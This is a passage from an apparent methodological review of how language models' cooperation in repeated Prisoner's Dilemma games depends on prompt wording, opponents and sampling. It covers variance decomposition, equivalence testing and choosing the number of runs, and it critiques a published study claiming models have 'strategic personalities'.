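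In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of decisions when the persona was written in sentences and 23.0 per cent when it was written as a list, a fall of 75.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 62 to 88). Against the four fixed programs, the same rewrite changed the cooperation rate by 27.1 points on average, so $S_{\text{fixed}}$ is 0.271, $S_{\text{self}}$ is 0.752 and the gap is 0.481. The table gives both sensitivities in percentage points, first against fixed opponents and then in self-play.

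| Versions compared | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and list | 27.1, 75.2 | 31.5, 77.7 | 7.0, 35.7 | 10.1, 1.3 |
| Sentences and table | 58.9, 1.2 | 42.9, 14.3 | 7.4, 36.0 | 5.5, 7.7 |
| List and table | 31.8, 74.0 | 24.4, 63.3 | 0.4, 0.3 | 5.4, 6.3 |

Mutual defection replaced nearly all the lost cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2. Their average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round, which is possible only if the list produced about 73 more rounds of mutual defection per hundred and just 5 more in which one copy defected alone. The width of the confidence interval implies that the change in cooperation varied between runs with a standard deviation of roughly 35 percentage points. The figure would have been about 42 if every run with the list had been either all cooperation or all defection. Many pairs therefore probably settled into one or the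 other, with few games close to the average cooperation rate of 23 per cent.

Whether self-play amplifies or attenuates GPT-5.2's persona effect depends on which two personas the tester compares. In the first row, self-play amplified the effect in three models, including GPT-5.2, and attenuated it in DeepSeek. In the second row, it strongly attenuated the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude, and GPT-5.2's gap of −0.578 is larger in magnitude than its positive gap in the first row. The paper's main summary describes only the first row.

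### Do the three personas mean the same?

The three texts are short enough to compare phrase by phrase:

| Content | Sentences | List | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | "a strategic participant" | none | none |
| Payoff | "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | as in the list, labelled "Goal" |
| Opponent | "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | the same without "behavior" | as in the list, labelled "Observation focus" |
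| Strategy | "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | the same without "your" | as in the list, labelled "Strategy" |
| Manner | "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | as in the list, labelled "Style" |

The list is shorter than the original prompt (20 words against 27), although the paper calls it "descriptive". It adds no goal and no fact about the game or the opponent, so GPT-5.2's fall can't be a sensible response to new information.

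The rewrite shifts the emphasis. In the sentences, being competitive is a condition attached to the pursuit of long-term payoff, while in the list it is a separate command that comes last but has the same standing as the payoff. A reader could take the list as asking for a slightly more aggressive player. A strict test of format changes keeps the words and alters only the layout, so by that standard the 75-point difference should be attributed to a light rewrite and not to bullet points alone.

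The table partly tests this, because it repeats the list's phrases almost exactly. In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the list, so those phrases cannot be the whole cause. The table's labels may have restored the original emphasis by marking the payoff as the goal and competitiveness as a style. Gemini cooperated about 36 points less with either the list or the table than with the sentences, which fits a different explanation. Testing two more versions would help settle the matter: the original sentences split into bullets word for word, and the list's phrases run together as prose.

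### Two effects that do not add up

In an earlier paper on the same game, Ye and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's earnings under the three personas against the always-cooperator. Against this opponent, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the model's average earnings determine its cooperation rate. The model earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the sentences, so it must have always defected when given the table and always cooperated when given the sentences. It earned 1.46 points more per round with the table than with the list, so it cooperated in 73 per cent of rounds when given the list.

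| Persona | Against the always-cooperator | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 100% | 98% |
| List | 73% | 23% |
| Table | 0% | 97% |

Suppose a tester starts with the persona written in sentences, playing against the always-cooperator, and changes one thing at a time. Switching the persona to a table lowers cooperation by 100 points, and switching the opponent to a copy of the model lowers it by 2. From these results, the tester would expect almost no cooperation from the table persona in self-play, but it cooperated 97 per cent of the time. The tester would also conclude that switching to the list matters much less than switching to the table, when the reverse is true between copies.

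Feedback between the copies could explain the result for the list. Suppose a player cooperates 73 per cent of the time in the first round and after its opponent cooperates, but never after its opponent defects. Over ten rounds, it would cooperate 73 per cent of the time against the always-cooperator but only 26 per cent of the time against a copy of itself, which is close to GPT-5.2's 23 per cent.

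Feedback cannot explain the result for the table, because GPT-5.2's behaviour with that persona already differed between opponents in the first round, before either player had seen a move. It defected against the always-cooperator in almost every round, including the first. In self-play it defected in only 3 per cent of decisions, so even if all those defections came in round one, it cooperated in that round about 70 per cent of the time.

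The likely reason is how the prompts describe the opponent. In the prompt for the fixed opponents, the opponent "follows a fixed external policy, unknown to you". In the self-play prompt, the other agent is "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". A model could take the self-play description as a sign that both players will reach the same conclusion, as several models apparently did when Kundu and colleagues gave them a similarity score. It could also take the fixed-policy description as a hint that the opponent won't retaliate. The gap *A* therefore mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of the different descriptions, so Ye and colleagues' explanation, which relies on interaction alone, is too simple.

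Using one neutral description for every opponent would remove the problem. The existing data can also help, because the researchers computed the gap for each round, and round one isolates the effect of the description. Researchers could also record one copy's moves in a self-play game and replay them to a model with the other persona, under the same description of the opponent. The model would then face moves typical of self-play from an opponent that cannot react.

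### Framing and the layout of the history

In self-play, the other two changes had smaller effects than the persona, except that framing moved DeepSeek's cooperation rate slightly more than the persona did. The table shows the largest difference between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

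| Part of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| History | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The moral framing offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. It raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19.3 percentage points over the standard framing, but by only 2.2 for DeepSeek, and it had no clear effect on Claude or Gemini. The risk framing calls cooperation "safer but vulnerable", which is misleading because cooperating can earn 0 points while defecting never earns less than 1. A change in behaviour under this framing may therefore be a response to the inaccurate description of the game.

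If the moral version scored 19.3 points above the standard one in the framing runs, the standard one scored at most 80.7 per cent. In the persona runs, GPT-5.2 scored 98.2 per cent with the same persona and action labels. The paper does not discuss this difference, but it prints a different wording of the rules for each set of runs. The wording for the framing runs tells the model to maximise its total points and does not mention that the other player is a model. Whatever the cause, two prompts that most readers would call standard produced scores at least 17 points apart.

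GPT-5.2 cooperated 6.2 points less when the history was presented in sentences instead of a table. Gemini's result is harder to interpret. The same change moved its cooperation rate by 13.8 points in self-play but only 1.8 points against fixed opponents. The paper counts this as amplification because the self-play difference is larger and the interval for the gap between the two excludes zero. But the self-play difference could be due to chance, and the researchers did not adjust the intervals for the number of gaps they tested.

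There were 48 such gaps, from 12 pairs of versions and four models. By the paper's criterion, 9 show amplification, 15 show attenuation and 24 show no detectable difference. These results are not independent, because the pairs overlap, but they do not support a general rule that prompt effects are larger when models play each other.

### Why self-play can hide a difference

A prompt can change how a model responds to defection without changing how it plays against a copy of itself, if the two copies always cooperate. Suppose a player cooperates in the first round and whenever its opponent has just cooperated, and a new prompt raises its chance of cooperating after a defection from 0 to 40 per cent. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always defects, its expected cooperation rate rises from 10 to 46 per cent. In self-play the rate stays at 100 per cent because neither copy defects.

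In all six comparisons, changing the layout of the history affected Claude less in self-play than against fixed opponents. The largest effect against fixed opponents was 11.4 points, compared with 2.3 in self-play. This may be because copies of Claude rarely defected against each other. In the persona runs with the persona written in sentences, they cooperated at least 78 per cent of the time, so they probably had few defections to respond to.

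DeepSeek's small response to the list looks more like tolerance of defection. Judging by the payoffs, the list led one copy to defect alone in about 3 more rounds per hundred, but mutual defection barely increased. Copies of GPT-5.2 with the list mostly ended up defecting together, whereas DeepSeek's extra defections apparently did not lead the other copy to defect too.

A new prompt can also change a player's two responses in opposite directions. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the player's choices depend less on its opponent's. Its long-run cooperation falls by 30 percentage points against an always-cooperator, rises by 30 against an always-defector and stays at 50 per cent against a random player, tit-for-tat or its own copy. Here $S_{\text{fixed}}$ is 0.15 and $S_{\text{self}}$ is 0. LaPorte and Nowak show this geometrically. On a chart of *p* against *q*,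 all strategies with the same cooperativity lie on a straight line through tit-for-tat. A prompt that moves a model any distance along such a line leaves its long-run cooperation rate in self-play unchanged.

Some players tend to do the opposite of what their opponent last did, so *r* is negative. In self-play, each extra cooperation then makes the copy less likely to cooperate, which cancels part of the original change. With *q* at 0.8, raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.25 raises cooperation by 2.5 points against a random opponent but only 1.6 in self-play. Such a player would be odd in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Snowdrift a selfish player does best by doing the opposite of the other player. Prompt effects might therefore shrink in Snowdrift and grow in the Stag Hunt, where a selfish player does best by matching the other. Ye and colleagues' experiment cannot test this because it used only the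 Prisoner's Dilemma.

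## Separating the sources of variation and choosing the number of runs

A persona written as a list lowered cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 75 points, an effect large enough to notice without statistics. Most differences are smaller, and for those the tester has to estimate how much of the variation comes from the prompt, the opponent, the interaction between them and random sampling. The part that comes from each source is called a variance component.

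### Prompts and repeats

Take a one-round game, so that every run is a single decision. Under prompt *i*, the model cooperates with probability $p_i$. Suppose that across a large family of prompts these probabilities have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so a typical prompt is about 20 percentage points from the mean. A yes-or-no decision with a mean of 0.5 has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which splits into two components:

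$$0.25 = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{0.04,\ \text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{0.21,\ \text{sampling}}.$$

If the tester draws *V* prompts from the family and runs each one *R* times, the average cooperation rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{V}+\frac{0.21}{VR}}.$$

The table shows four ways to spend 1,000 decisions.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Variance from prompts | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
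|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.00021 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.00021 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.00021 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00021 | 0.016 |

With one prompt, the standard error would stay near 0.20 even after a million runs, because repeated runs reduce only the sampling term, not the error from using a single prompt.

A tester with one prompt can't see this error either. If the model cooperates in 500 of the 1,000 runs, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 47 to 53 per cent. That interval is good for this prompt, but the average over the family could easily be 30 points away. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Messing had judge models do the voting and calculated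 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, only 78 per cent of these intervals contained the average over all three judges and five prompts. This share was lower than with 100 matches because the extra data narrowed each interval around the result for its own judge and prompt.

Pooling all the decisions can also make an interval too wide. Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies to Foster's balanced prompts, so each action came up exactly half the time. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, but repeating the experiment with the same 12 versions would almost certainly give exactly half again. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found both errors in one dataset of coding problems. Their pooled intervals were about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and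 about twice the correct width for a claim about the problems tested. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the American standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions.

In practice the tester has to estimate the 0.04 variance between prompts, and the variance of the observed rates overstates it. With 20 runs per prompt, sampling adds 0.21/20, or about 0.01, to the variance of the observed rates, so the tester subtracts that amount. The estimate is still rough with few prompts, and impossible with only one. With ten prompts, an estimate of 0.04 is compatible with true values from about 0.02 to 0.13, if the prompts' rates are roughly normally distributed.

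### Adding opponents

In a crossed design, the tester runs every prompt against every opponent. Suppose two prompts and two opponents give these cooperation rates:

| | Always-cooperator | Always-defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| **Prompt 2** | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| **Average** | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Cooperation is 10 points above the overall average with prompt 1 and 20 points above it against the always-cooperator. If the two effects just added, prompt 1 would produce 80 per cent cooperation against the always-cooperator. The actual rate is 90 per cent, so the interaction is 10 points. It is also 10 points, up or down, in the other three cells. Squaring the effects gives variances of 0.01 for prompts, 0.04 for opponents and 0.01 for the interaction, which add up to the 0.06 variance of the four rates.

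With *V* prompts, *O* opponents and *R* runs of each combination, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{opponent}}}{O}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{VO}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{VOR}.$$

This formula treats prompts and opponents as random draws from larger groups. If the claim covers only the opponents the tester lists, the second term disappears.

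Separating the interaction from sampling noise takes at least two runs per combination. Even then, noise can make up much of what looks like interaction. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compared how well 12 models played 50 strategic games. The interaction between model and game had a raw variance of 0.48, which fell to 0.26 after correcting for noise. The differences between the models' average strengths had a variance of 0.76. So which model was stronger depended partly on the game, but much less than it appeared to from the raw scores.

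### Samples and fixed lists

This way of splitting variance comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Psychologists used it to estimate, for example, how much an essay's mark depends on who marked it and on which day. A "G-study" estimates the variance components, and a "D-study" uses them to predict the error of other designs. The table of four ways to allocate 1,000 decisions is a small D-study.

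The theory requires the tester to decide which factors have levels that are a sample from a larger set. Averaging over more levels of those factors reduces the error, and the tester should report each level of the other factors separately.

| Factor | Usual treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | sample | more runs are more draws from the same probabilities |
| Equivalent wordings | sample, if the tester drew them from a defined family | the claim should also hold for wordings nobody tested |
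| Framings, personas, languages | level by level | a change of meaning may justify different behaviour |
| Opponents | level by level for named programs, sample for draws from a pool | an average over tit-for-tat and always-defect describes no real opponent |
| Temperature, reasoning effort | level by level | somebody chooses the setting |
| Models | level by level | nobody has a population of models to draw from |

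Messing compares temperature to the dose of a drug, which a researcher varies on purpose. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models. It describes the differences between its six model versions but does not generalise to other language models, because the six are not a random sample.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how misleading repeatability can be. In the simulation, three models rate 120 written requests by language learners, and each model rates every request five times with each of four versions of the prompt. Repeated ratings by one model with one prompt have an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient of a single rating is only 0.74. This coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the requests when prompts and models count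 as sources of error. Five repeats raise it to 0.78, while four ratings from two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose how much variance each source contributes, so these figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for real models.

The coefficient leaves out any effect that raises or lowers every score equally, because such an effect cannot change a ranking. In a game study that ranks models by cooperation, a prompt that lowers every model's rate by 20 points leaves the ranking unchanged. A prompt can change the ranking only through its interaction with the model, meaning that it affects some models more than others. The uncertainty reported for an absolute rate, such as one model cooperating 70 per cent of the time, has to include both the shared effect and the interaction.

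### Rounds within a run

The rounds of a repeated game are not independent observations. If a model and its copy start defecting in round two and never stop, the next eight rounds add almost no information about how often cooperation breaks down in such games.

Treating the *n* rounds of each run as independent understates the variance by a factor of roughly 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two rounds of the same run. With ten rounds and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 300 decisions from 30 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the model makes the same choice in every round of a run, whether cooperation or defection, the 300 decisions provide only as much information as 30 independent ones.

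Ye and colleagues gave an interval of 62 to 88 points for GPT-5.2's fall in self-play, treating each run as one observation. Each condition had 30 runs of ten rounds with two copies of the model, which makes 600 decisions. Treating all 600 as independent would have produced an interval of about 72 to 79 points, about a quarter as wide.

The unit of analysis should be large enough that nothing carries over from one unit to the next. Huynh and colleagues used the whole game between two copies of a model as the unit, because each copy's moves depend on the other's. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) did the same for a game in which several players share a history and a lottery. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, some agents remembered earlier games, so the unit was the whole series of games.

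The simplest analysis reduces each run to one number, its cooperation rate, and takes the mean and standard deviation of those numbers. It needs no assumption about how the rounds depend on each other, but it discards information about what happened within each run.

A mixed model keeps the individual rounds. For round *t* of run *j* with prompt *i*, one version is

$$\log\frac{P(C)}{1-P(C)} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + \beta\,y_{t-1},$$

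where $a_i$ is the prompt's effect, $b_{ij}$ is the run's effect and $y_{t-1}$ is 1 if the opponent has just cooperated and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β measures conditional cooperation. The model assumes that these terms explain all the dependence between rounds, which would be wrong for a grim-trigger player because it also responds to older defections.

A bootstrap over runs makes fewer assumptions. From 30 runs, a program draws 30 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. This also works for the probability of cooperating after a defection, even if some runs contain no defection, because the program pools the rounds from all the drawn runs before calculating the probability.

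If the claim is about a family of prompts, the program has to draw the prompts first and then the runs within each prompt. With few prompts, this can make the intervals too narrow. Foster had only 12 prompt versions and used a wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps all 12 in every repetition and multiplies each version's deviations from the fitted result by a random weight.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show stability

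Suppose a model cooperates in 18 of 30 one-round games under one wording and in 12 of 30 under another. The rate has dropped by 20 percentage points, but the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant. This result does not show that the model is stable, because with few enough runs the test would find no significant difference for any model.

In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend equivalence testing instead. The tester chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, for example 5 points either way. One test then checks whether the data rule out a rise of 5 points or more, and another does the same for a fall. If the data rule out both, the two conditions count as equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between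 −5 and +5.

For one-shot choices with a cooperation rate near one half and *n* decisions per condition, the interval extends

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

on either side of the observed difference. Even if that difference is exactly zero, bounding it within 5 points takes about 541 decisions per condition. Thirty decisions bound it only within about 21 points.

A tester should plan for more than 541 decisions per condition, because two identical conditions will rarely give identical results. A test needs about 1,700 per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence when there is no true difference. Rates near zero or 100 per cent need fewer because they vary less.

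In a repeated game, the same calculation applies to runs. A 5-point margin requires at least about 265 runs per condition if the cooperation rates of separate runs have a standard deviation of 35 points, but only 22 if the standard deviation is 10 points.

Real results are close to these numbers. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring, compared six conditions with 530 dialogues in each. Only three of the 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent within 5 points, but all 15 were equivalent within 10. A difference can also be real but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) compared puzzles in English and Korean and detected a difference for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points. For all 12 models that scored well enough to be tested, results in the two languages were equivalent within the chosen margin of 10 points.

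The outcome of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin, and a tester who picks it after seeing the data can make almost any result count as equivalent. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. For a ranking of models, a sensible margin would be smaller than the gaps between them. Showing that two prompts are equivalent is not enough to support a claim about a whole family of prompts, which requires an estimate of the variance between them.

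### Paired designs and multiple comparisons

A tester who compares two models should normally give them the same prompts. Suppose each model's cooperation rate has a variance of 0.04 between prompts, and the tester runs ten prompts 100 times each. With separate prompts for each model, the difference between their average rates has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If both models get the same prompts and their rates have a correlation of 0.75 across prompts, the standard error falls to about 5 points, because a prompt that raises one model's rate usually raises the other's.

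Pairing increases the standard error when the models respond in opposite directions. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard error would be about 11 points. Negative correlations do occur in games. When Huynh and colleagues changed the payoff multiplier, the two models' curves were negatively correlated in six of the ten pairs.

Matching runs by random seed, which Ye and colleagues did along with paired tests, usually helps less. A shared seed mainly matches the random choices made by the tester's own program, such as a random opponent's moves.

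Testing many differences produces false alarms. Twelve prompt versions form 66 pairs, and at the 0.05 threshold about three will look different by chance. One remedy is to first test whether all the versions could share a single probability. Foster ran this test for the three open models when they answered without reasoning, and rejected a shared probability in 35 of 36 cases.

Another remedy is the Holm correction. With *m* tests, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the group of tests at 5 per cent or less. Ye and colleagues applied it separately to each combination of model, part of the prompt and outcome, which makes 12 groups for each outcome. If no prompt had any effect and the groups were independent, the chance of at least one false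 alarm across the 12 would be about 46 per cent. Applied this way, the correction suits a claim about one model and one part of the prompt, but not a claim that at least one of the models is sensitive to some part of the prompt.

Selecting a prompt because of its result creates a bias that correcting the p-values won't remove. If a tester draws ten prompts from the family with a variance of 0.04 and reports only the most cooperative one, the reported rate will be about 31 percentage points above the family's average. Messing calculated the equivalent bias for Chatbot Arena, where a developer who submits 27 versions of a model and reports the best can expect to gain 56 rating points if one judge and one prompt decide the scores. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the gain to 32 points.

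### How large the components are

No study has estimated all these components for a wide range of games, but research on other tasks suggests how large they might be. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to a game study. In it, 12 models suggested unusual uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each.

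| Source | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model–prompt interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

The prompt had a large effect on one measure and almost none on the other, although both came from the same replies. In games, the prompt could likewise affect the average cooperation rate and the response to a defection to different degrees, so the variation in each needs to be decomposed separately.

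The 36 per cent is a poor estimate of sensitivity to format because five of the ten prompts gave substantially different instructions. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The four minor variations, such as a paraphrase and added spelling errors, scored about the same as the original prompt. Haase and colleagues also give a very narrow interval for the prompt's share, 35.8 to 37.1 per cent. They calculated it by resampling replies while keeping the ten prompts fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from using only ten prompts.

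The share of variance attributed to prompt wording can depend on whether a study decomposes the variance of the average score or of individual answers. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Messing decomposed the variance of the average score and found that wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) decomposed the variance of individual answers and attributed more than half of it to changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. Both results can hold because a new wording that makes one answer wrong and another right changes both answers without changing the average.

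The larger figure is more relevant to games, because a study of the Prisoner's Dilemma uses one game rather than hundreds of questions over which the effects of wording changes could cancel out. However, Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes sampling noise and is an upper limit on the effect of wording. Their finding that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases has the same limitation, since noise alone can make two closely matched models swap places.

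Messing's small figure also depended on which prompts counted as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Including that prompt and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the share for wording from 2.7 to 70 per cent. A game study could make the same mistake by counting unreadable replies as defections.

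In Messing's test of safety ratings, the choice of judge model was the largest component of variation, at 44 per cent. Most games don't need a judge model, because a few lines of code can read the move, so this result does not carry over to them. The choice of judge could matter if a model has to decide whether a long negotiation was cooperative.

### How much repeats help

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 coding problems, with two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the service allowed it. They calculated a ceiling on the benefit of repeats:

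$$\frac{\text{variance with one run}}{\text{variance with endless runs}} = 1+\frac{\text{sampling variance}}{\text{variance between problems}}.$$

The median ceiling was 1.34, so even unlimited repeat runs would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14 per cent. About 80 per cent of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, so there was little run-to-run noise to average out.

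Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them question by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

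The results are compatible because Wang studied differences between models, while Zhou and colleagues studied the score of one model. Similar models tend to fail the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Sampling noise doesn't cancel, so repeats are more useful for comparing models than for scoring one. The variation may not cancel in game studies, because models often react to the same change in a game in opposite directions.

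Temperature also affects which source of variation is larger. On one coding test, Wang found that it was sampling noise at a temperature of 0.8 and differences between questions at 0.2, with about the same total. For a one-token choice in a game at temperature 0, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1. If half the prompts lead to cooperation, the entire variance of 0.25 lies between prompts, and repeats do not narrow the interval. In the earlier example, where the variance between prompts is 0.04 and the sampling variance is 0.21, the ceiling is 6.25, so repeats can narrow the interval by up to 60 per cent. The formula therefore applies to games, but the 14 per cent figure does not.

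### Choosing the number of runs

If new prompts cost nothing, the best way to estimate an average over a family is to run each prompt once. But somebody has to write each prompt and check that it is equivalent. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per item as

$$R^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{sampling variance}}{\text{variance between items}}\times\frac{\text{cost of an item}}{\text{cost of a run}}}.$$

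With the example's variances, and if each prompt uses as much of the budget as 20 runs, this comes to about ten runs per prompt. A budget equivalent to 1,000 runs then covers 33 prompts with ten runs each, and the standard error is about 4 points. Using the budget for eight prompts with 100 runs each would give a standard error of about 7 points.

The variances have to be estimated from a pilot. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per item were enough for a rough estimate of the ceiling, while Kishore recommends six to ten wordings because estimates from three or four are very unreliable. Beyond that, enlarging the design soon adds little precision. In Messing's safety test, using three prompts and three judges was projected to cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the original cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, would have cut it by only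 about 5 per cent more at 120 times the cost.

Running many prompts a few times each estimates the average efficiently, but it doesn't reliably identify which wordings cause trouble. With ten runs, a prompt's cooperation rate has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, compared with about 10 for 100 runs. A tester who needs both the average and the troublesome wordings can start with this design, then rerun the most extreme prompts at least 100 times each. The estimates for those prompts should use only the new runs, because luck probably contributed to their extreme results in the first runs.

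## A published claim about 25 models, examined

Affonso concluded in April 2026 that language models have "strategic personalities", coherent patterns of play that come from their developers' training. The study covers 25 models from seven companies, playing 38 games that range from prisoner's dilemmas to auctions and bargaining. It avoids several common mistakes and includes enough numbers for readers to check much of the rest.

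### The design and the cooperation rates

The models took part in two different experiments:

| | Mostly smaller models | Frontier models (a company's most capable) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 16 | 9 |
| Examples | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Opponents | one another, their own copies and fixed strategies | fixed strategies only |
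| Trials per condition | 5 | 1 |
| Trials in the model list | 47,969 | 3,937 |

A trial is one complete game. The trial counts in the model list add up to the paper's headline figure of 51,906, but the methods section gives 54,560 for the first group and about 3,300 for the second, almost 6,000 more in total. Unreadable answers were too rare to explain the difference.

The models scored similarly in coordination and competition but very differently in cooperation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent. Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but that ratio is sensitive to small changes in Nano's rate. It would be 72-fold at the lower end of Nano's 95 per cent interval (1.0 per cent) and 38-fold at the upper end (1.9 per cent). The gap of 70 percentage points is a steadier measure because it changes by less than one point across the same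 interval.

The paper is inconsistent about what these rates measure. One chart labels them as Prisoner's Dilemma rates, while the results table attributes them to all ten cooperation games, which include public goods games and a shared-resource dilemma. The four prisoner's dilemmas also differ slightly from one another. In the harshest, a lone defector earns 7 points and mutual cooperation earns 3 each, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5. They would outscore steady cooperators but have a cooperation rate of only 50 per cent.

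### From different rates to a personality

The argument for strategic personalities has two premises:

1. The models' cooperation rates differ.
2. The prompt, the opponents and the sampling settings do not explain the difference.

If both are true, the difference comes from the models. The rates certainly differ, as the 95 per cent interval for Opus runs from 64 to 79 per cent, far above Nano's. The interval's width matches a calculation that treats each game, not each round, as one observation.

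The evidence is mixed on whether prompt wording explains the gaps between models. All the models received the same prompts, so the wording could have produced the gaps only by affecting some models more than others. Affonso randomised the letters and order of the options, and registered tests of different cover stories, goals and personality prompts, but did not run them at scale. For comparison, rewriting a persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation in self-play by 75 points, more than the gap between Opus and Nano.

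The randomisation may also have caused a problem. According to the supplement, a letter could stand for cooperation in one round and defection in the next. Unless the program also relabelled the history, a model reading that both players had picked J could have mistaken cooperation for defection, or the reverse.

Every trial used a temperature of 1.0, which is fair to all the models but doesn't show whether their ranking would hold at another temperature. The evidence on reasoning is better. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 per cent of rounds without reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5 per cent without and 26.5 per cent with it. Each figure comes from more than 500 games, so they are good evidence that the test gives repeatable results and that reasoning hardly changed these two models' average cooperation.

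### Unequal opponents

The four frontier Claude models cooperated 69.0 to 71.5 per cent of the time, about 30 percentage points more than Claude Haiku 4.5. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku played both fixed strategies and other language models, while the frontier models played only fixed strategies, so the difference in opponents may explain some of the gap.

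The study reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected, and how many rounds of each kind there were. These counts show that the models faced very different opponents. The last column below, newly calculated from the published figures, estimates how often each model would have cooperated after the first round if its opponents had cooperated exactly half the time.

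| Model | Published rate | Rounds after a cooperation by the opponent | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Estimate at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 72% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 67% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 53% | 34.0% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 62% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 50% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 37% |
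| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 31% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% |

The first three models are from the frontier experiment. The gap between Opus and Haiku falls from about 31 points to 12 when their opponents are equally cooperative. If both had faced opponents that cooperated 72 per cent of the time, as Opus's did, the gap would be 17 points. The opponents' moves therefore account for roughly half of the 31-point gap.

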